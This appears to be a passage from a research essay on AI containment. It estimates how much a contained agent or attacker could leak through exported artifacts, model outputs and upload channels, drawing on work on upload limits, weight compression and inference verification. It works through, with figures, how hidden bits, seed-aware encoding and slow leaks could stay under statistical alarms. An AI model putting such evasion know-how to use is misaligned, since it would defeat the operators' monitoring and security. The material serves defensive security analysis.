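Ker suggests that defenders could subtract the largest innocent error they consider possible before judging a collection. This prevents false alarms but makes small payloads impossible to detect. If operators allow for a drift of 0.1 standard deviations, an agent can hide ten bits in every artifact and stay within the allowance indefinitely.

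Some features of research artifacts have a known honest distribution. Random seeds and the order of items in a shuffled list, for example, should be evenly distributed. The gate can set these features itself, so they need no testing. That leaves features such as wording and the selection of results for statistical testing, and operators know least about how these vary in honest work.

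## What leaks over six months, worked through with numbers

Statistical tests can miss an agent that leaks slowly, so operators need to know how much it could leak in total. Slow leaks are least worrying for the weights of a frontier model, because a thief has to get a terabyte or more out. Most published work on limiting output is about protecting weights, but it covers data centres that serve customers, not research facilities.

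### Limiting uploads

In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Redwood Research, 2024), Ryan Greenblatt suggested protecting a model's weights by putting a fixed limit on the total data the data centre could upload. If the weights were larger than the limit, an attacker who had taken over every server inside still could not send them out.

The limit has to leave room for the text that customers pay for. Greenblatt expected this text to be at most a few orders of magnitude larger than the weights of a company's best model, because a company with more demand than that would do better to train a stronger model. To compress the text, he proposed putting a weaker model on both sides of the boundary to predict the stronger model's words. The data centre would then send only the bits needed to correct the predictions.

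As an example, he imagined a future GPT-6 with 100 terabytes of weights writing a 100,000-token book for each of 8 billion people. At 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up 10 terabytes, a tenth the size of the weights. At 1 bit per token, they would be as large as the weights. In an experiment for the same post, Fabien Roger got the rate below 1 bit per token with small models, but 0.1 looked unlikely without further measures.

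Greenblatt, who wrote that he was not a security expert, estimated about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force attackers to break the data centre's physical security. He estimated about a 60% chance that compressing and restricting uploads would be useful even without a strong guarantee.

He also proposed upload cables that physically could not exceed a certain rate, so sending the weights would take a long time even if the monitoring failed. Splitters on the fibre would feed several independent meters, and an attacker would have to fool all of them. A limit like this is much easier to check than a program that looks for suspicious content. In the comments on *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Rinberg says it should take fewer than 200 lines of code, or could simply be "the width of a wire".

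Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes limits of this kind in use. The company restricts outgoing bandwidth, and its security systems can block traffic when unusual use suggests that someone is stealing weights. It aims eventually to set the limits low enough that stealing the weights before being detected would be very difficult. Setting limits also forced the company to find out how data leaves its systems. Anthropic's report on the same safeguards lists bandwidth controls among its measures against non-state attackers, so this example does not show that they protect against the nation states that an air-gapped facility has to consider.

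### Legitimate traffic can be as large as the weights

*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model takes up about 1 TB. A limit on outgoing data high enough to serve customers would therefore let a thief take the weights in a day. The traffic figure is a rough extrapolation from public data on another service. A commenter suggested 1 to 10 TB for both the model's size and the daily traffic per data centre, and Rinberg largely agreed.

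The post calculates how much longer the theft would take if the data centre compressed its legitimate text and lowered the limit to match. It also considers a small company that runs a public model with a private 100 MB adapter and sends out 1 GB a day.

| How the text leaves | Time to steal 1 TB of weights | Time to steal a 100 MB adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 1 day | 2.4 hours |
| Compressed with a general model | 5 days | 12 hours |
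| Compressed with a model adapted to the topic | 10 days | 1 day |
| Rewritten briefly, then compressed | 20 days | 2 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers, if they always worked | 250 days | 25 days |

These times assume that the thief uses every permitted byte, which would leave nothing for customers. Another commenter objected that someone would notice if every request failed for 24 hours. Rinberg replied that a thief who could use only 10% of the traffic would need ten times as long. He sees the limit as a backstop that gives monitoring and incident response time to work.

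### Thieves can compress weights too

A thief can compress a model's weights much further than engineers who shrink a model for everyday use, because the thief's compressed copy doesn't have to run efficiently and any damage can be repaired later. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does this by replacing small groups of weights with the nearest entries in a shared codebook, then doing the same with the errors that remain. Further training after the theft restores most of the model's abilities.

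They compressed Qwen2-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters, to 1.15 bits per parameter. After repair training on a billion tokens, it scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, compared with 56.5% before compression. Random weights given the same training scored 25.6%, about the level of guessing, so the knowledge must have come from the compressed weights. The paper calls this 16-fold compression, but going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold.

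The evidence for larger models is weaker. Qwen2-7B fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at 1.52 bits per parameter, although it received only a twentieth as much repair training. Brown and colleagues also suggest 160-fold compression for Llama-3-70B, but they based that figure on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals and did not test whether the compressed model still worked.

Even the smaller figure removes much of what the defender gains from an upload limit. A terabyte of weights stored at one byte per parameter would shrink to 144 GB at 1.15 bits per parameter, so a theft that took ten days under the limit would take about a day and a half.

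Brown and colleagues give a formula for the number of days a theft takes when the thief hides data in responses to accounts under its control:

T = Mc / (ENs).

M is the size of the weights in bits, and c is the fraction left after compression. E is the number of bits each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts, and s is the share of the bits that can hold hidden data.

For a model like GPT-4, they assume M = 2.88 × 10¹³, 200,000 accounts each receiving ten pages of text a day (240,000 bits), and s = 0.1. Without compression, the theft takes 6,000 days. With c = 1/32, it takes 188 days, or about six months. If the defender has a 0.1% chance of noticing each day, compression raises the thief's chance of finishing undetected from about 0.2% to 83%.

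Compression to 1/32 probably does more damage than those odds suggest, because Qwen2-1.5B had already dropped to 48.4% at about 1/28. The constant 0.1% is also a guess, and it does not rise when the thief sends more. But the formula shows how much the type of output matters. If each account also receives one image a day, the two times fall to 118 days and four days. A research facility that exports figures as image files would face the same problem unless its gate redrew them.

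Brown and colleagues tested three defences. Training a model to resist compression made its weights only 3% to 10% harder to compress. The second defence regularly rearranges the weights without changing what the model does, so that pieces stolen on different days do not fit together. An attacker can undo some of this by converting each piece to a standard arrangement, although rebuilding a whole model this way proved much harder. The third is a watermark that records when and where a copy was in use. It survived ordinary further training, but it can only help trace a theft after it happens.

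### Running the model again to check its output

A language model chooses each token using pseudorandom numbers generated from a short seed. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes that a trusted server check a random sample of responses using the same model, prompt and seed. If computers repeated the calculation exactly, every token from an honest server would match, and a compromised server could not hide data in its choice of tokens. In practice, small numerical differences leave about 2% of tokens uncertain, usually between two candidates.

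This lets the operators recalculate the baseline for honest output for each response, which they can't do with statistical tests on research papers. If the checker would accept A_t different tokens at position t, a response can carry at most the sum of log₂ A_t bits over all its positions. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the researchers report that less than 0.5% of the original capacity remained, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. At that capacity, stealing a terabyte through a terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of one.

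The calculation assumes an honest checking server, a log that nobody can alter and a sample that the attacker cannot predict. It also assumes the attacker has no other channel, such as timing.

The result depends on what the operators do with borderline tokens. The checker calls a token "suspicious" if the seed makes it unlikely but the model ranks it highly, and "dangerous" if the seed makes it unlikely and the model ranks it low. Rinberg and colleagues do not specify how to combine these labels across many responses. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tried sounding an alarm at the first dangerous token. An attacker without the seed hid 0.10 to 0.18 bits in each token by using only highly ranked tokens, and never set off the alarm. Nearly every honest series of 250 responses did. The 200-fold slowdown therefore requires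 a limit on suspicious tokens as well.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues propose an alarm that combines evidence across responses. It keeps a score that starts at 1. A mismatch that numerical noise rarely causes raises the score, and a response without one lowers it or leaves it unchanged. For honest traffic, the expected score never rises, so the chance that it reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring lasts. The actual method averages seven such scores and allows for errors in measuring honest traffic, which brings the limit on false alarms to 1%. Operators have to recalibrate it if the prompts or the serving software change.

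This alarm caught the attacker who didn't know the seed in every test, typically within 6 to 14 responses. An attacker who knew the seed could hide data where honest mismatches were common. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, that attacker sent 0.03 bits per token for 250 responses without being detected.

At about 280 tokens per response, the average for honest traffic in that test, a 256-bit key would fit into roughly 30 responses. Leaking a terabyte of weights would take about 17 months, even if the attacker used a terabyte of traffic every day. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues likewise conclude that such rates might slow the theft of weights enough but do not protect small secrets.

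Repeating the generation on a trusted server cannot stop a model that chooses to write the payload, because the server would produce the same text. Rinberg and colleagues exclude attacks in which revealing the weights is the model's intended behaviour. In a contained facility, the check would help against an agent that had tampered with the software that selects its tokens, but it would not detect a message encoded in the agent's choice of examples or findings.

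### Turning a rate into a total

Security standards have often set limits on leakage per second. The US Defense Department's Orange Book, a 1980s standard for evaluating secure computers, described covert channels below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings. It recommended that systems be able to audit channels faster than 0.1 bits per second. Slow channels were tolerated because removing them could be expensive and make the computer slower.

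There are 15,552,000 seconds in 180 days, which gives these totals:

| Tolerated rate | Total in 180 days | Time to leak a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bits per second | 194 KB | 43 minutes |
| 1 bit per second | 1.94 MB | 4 minutes 16 seconds |

A terabyte would take about 250,000 years to leak at 1 bit per second, so the threshold is strict for model weights but offers almost no protection for a key. The thresholds also apply to each channel separately, so a facility with ten channels, each leaking 1 bit per second, could lose ten times as much as a facility with one.

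### An account for 90,000 artifacts

Suppose a contained facility exports 500 text artifacts a day, each 20 KB (1 KB = 1,000 bytes). That is 10 MB a day, a hundred-thousandth of the post's estimate of OpenAI's traffic. Over 180 days, the facility exports 90,000 artifacts. The gate fixes the order, dates and number of releases, so only the contents can carry information.

The first way to do the account charges for everything in the compressed text, whether or not the agent chose it to send a message. With the compression ratio of 0.09 that Rinberg and colleagues measured on chatbot conversations, the charge per artifact is

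20,000 bytes × 8 × 0.09 = 14,400 bits.

At 500 artifacts a day, this comes to 900 KB a day and 162 MB in 180 days.

The second way counts only information that could survive paraphrasing, which Roger and Greenblatt estimate at 3 bits per kilobyte. Each artifact then carries 60 bits, and the total is 3.75 KB a day, or 675 KB in 180 days.

| Payload | Charging all compressed content | Assuming 3 hidden bits per KB |
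|---|---|---|
| 256-bit key | 1 artifact | 5 artifacts |
| Two lines of code (up to 1,280 bits) | 1 artifact | 22 artifacts |
| 100 MB adapter | 111 days | about 73 years |
| 1 TB of weights | about 3,000 years | about 730,000 years |

The ratio of 0.09 is an average for honest text, so the middle column is a worst-case bound only if the gate enforces it. To do that, the gate has to add up the actual compressed length of each artifact and stop exports when the day's total reaches 7.2 million bits. If it uses the average ratio instead, the column is an estimate.

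The right-hand column is based on a measurement of particular codes, so 675 KB is not a safe limit. The measurement doesn't apply to a facility that publishes drafts without paraphrasing them.

The compressed-text column includes the research itself, which the facility wants to publish, while the hidden-bits column counts information that an honest author would not add.

The columns differ by a factor of 240. This makes a large difference for the adapter, which could leak within the six months on the higher estimate but not within a human lifetime on the lower one. Even on the lower estimate, the key would leak in under 15 minutes if the facility releases its artifacts at even intervals.

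### Changing the assumptions

The charge of 14,400 bits comes from multiplying the file size by the ratio of 0.09. The original test applied that ratio to tokens, which gives 1.35 bits per token. A token is usually about four characters, so a 20 KB artifact has about 5,000 tokens and compresses to about 6,750 bits, less than half the original charge. Research papers may compress less well than the conversations in the test, so a real account would have to use each paper's measured compressed length.

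The next table keeps the output at 500 artifacts a day and changes what each one can carry:

| What the gate assumes or enforces | Bits per artifact | Total in 180 days | 256-bit key | 100 MB adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 20 KB files, no compression | 160,000 | 1.8 GB | 1 artifact | 10 days |
| Compression ratio of 0.18 | 28,800 | 324 MB | 1 artifact | 56 days |
| Compression to 1.35 bits per token | 6,750 | 76 MB | 1 artifact | 237 days |
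| 14 hidden bits per KB | 280 | 3.2 MB | 1 artifact | 16 years |
| Papers written from a 40-field outline | 160 | 1.8 MB | 2 artifacts | 27 years |
| Ten-bit experiment reports | 10 | 113 KB | 26 artifacts | 440 years |

The fourth row uses Shportko's estimate of what survived an adversarial paraphrase, so it applies only to the one code tested. The gate can enforce the limits in all the other rows. The outline's 160-bit limit is therefore a stronger guarantee than the measured 60 bits, even though it is higher.

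Total leakage falls in proportion to the number of artifacts published. At five artifacts a day instead of 500, and an estimated 60 bits each, 6.75 KB would leak in six months. That is still enough for more than 200 keys, and the first could leave within a day. Even one artifact a week would leak 1,560 bits, enough for six keys. To keep the total at 128 bits over 90,000 artifacts, the average would have to be 0.0014 bits per artifact. No gate could achieve that by cleaning text that the agent has written freely.

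The total is also very sensitive to exports that aren't text. A model with seven billion parameters, rounded to four bits each, takes up 3.5 GB. Exporting one such model would add as much as 22 times what the compressed text of all 90,000 artifacts adds, unless the operators retrained it from a recipe.

A small lapse at the gate adds proportionally more leakage when the artifacts themselves carry little. If the agent could choose the order of each day's 500 releases, it could send another 3,767 bits a day, or more than 14 keys. That would add only 0.05% to the total that counts compressed text, but about 13% to the total that assumes 60 hidden bits per artifact.

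If the gate refused a quarter of the artifacts at random, an agent using an erasure code could still leak the adapter within six months, in 148 days instead of 111.

Compressing the payload has a larger effect. At 1.15 bits per parameter, the terabyte of weights would take about 440 years to leak on the figures in the middle column of the main account, and about 105,000 years on those in the right-hand column. At 0.1 bits per parameter, which Brown and colleagues suggest but did not test on a working model, the 440 years would fall to 38. A facility with this little output can therefore protect a terabyte of weights much better than a data centre serving the public. Brown and colleagues did not study adapters, so their ratios may not apply to the 100 MB file, but a thief who halved its size would also halve the 111 days.

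Pooled detection could lower the amount an agent would risk sending. In the earlier illustration, where each hidden bit raises an artifact's score by 0.01 standard deviations, hiding 60 bits in all 90,000 artifacts would push the combined score 180 standard deviations above the honest average. An agent that wanted to stay within two standard deviations could hide only 60,000 bits in total, or 7.5 KB, which is still enough for 234 keys. This limit assumes that the operators know the honest average exactly.

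### Why harm does not follow the number of bits

The first 162 MB of a terabyte of weights is 0.016% of the file and is probably useless. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is far less valuable than the whole. But 162 MB could hold every password and cryptographic key in the facility, along with years of research notes.

If the agent compresses internal documents to 9% of their original size and the outside reader has the same compression model, even 675 KB can hold 7.5 MB of text, or 375 complete documents of 20 KB each. A few lines describing a secret training method would take up a tiny part of one document.

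Some small secrets also give access to large ones. Suppose an outsider has already copied an encrypted backup of the weights but cannot read it. Leaking the 256-bit key would be as damaging as leaking the whole terabyte of weights, but the ledger would record only 256 bits. Operators who set the key's budget by its size alone would underestimate the damage.

The value of a payload also changes over time. Rinberg and colleagues, in their work on checking outputs, note that a theft lasting months or years may deliver a model that is no longer valuable. A slow leak of weights can therefore fail even if it finishes. That delay does not protect a key that leaves in the first five artifacts, unless the operators replace it before anyone uses it.

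An attacker may not need to take the weights. Greenblatt warns that someone who has broken into a data centre could use the model there for unmonitored tasks. The results might be a short program or a plan that fits into a single artifact. An upload limit so low that exporting the weights would take 3,000 years would still let that artifact through on the first day.
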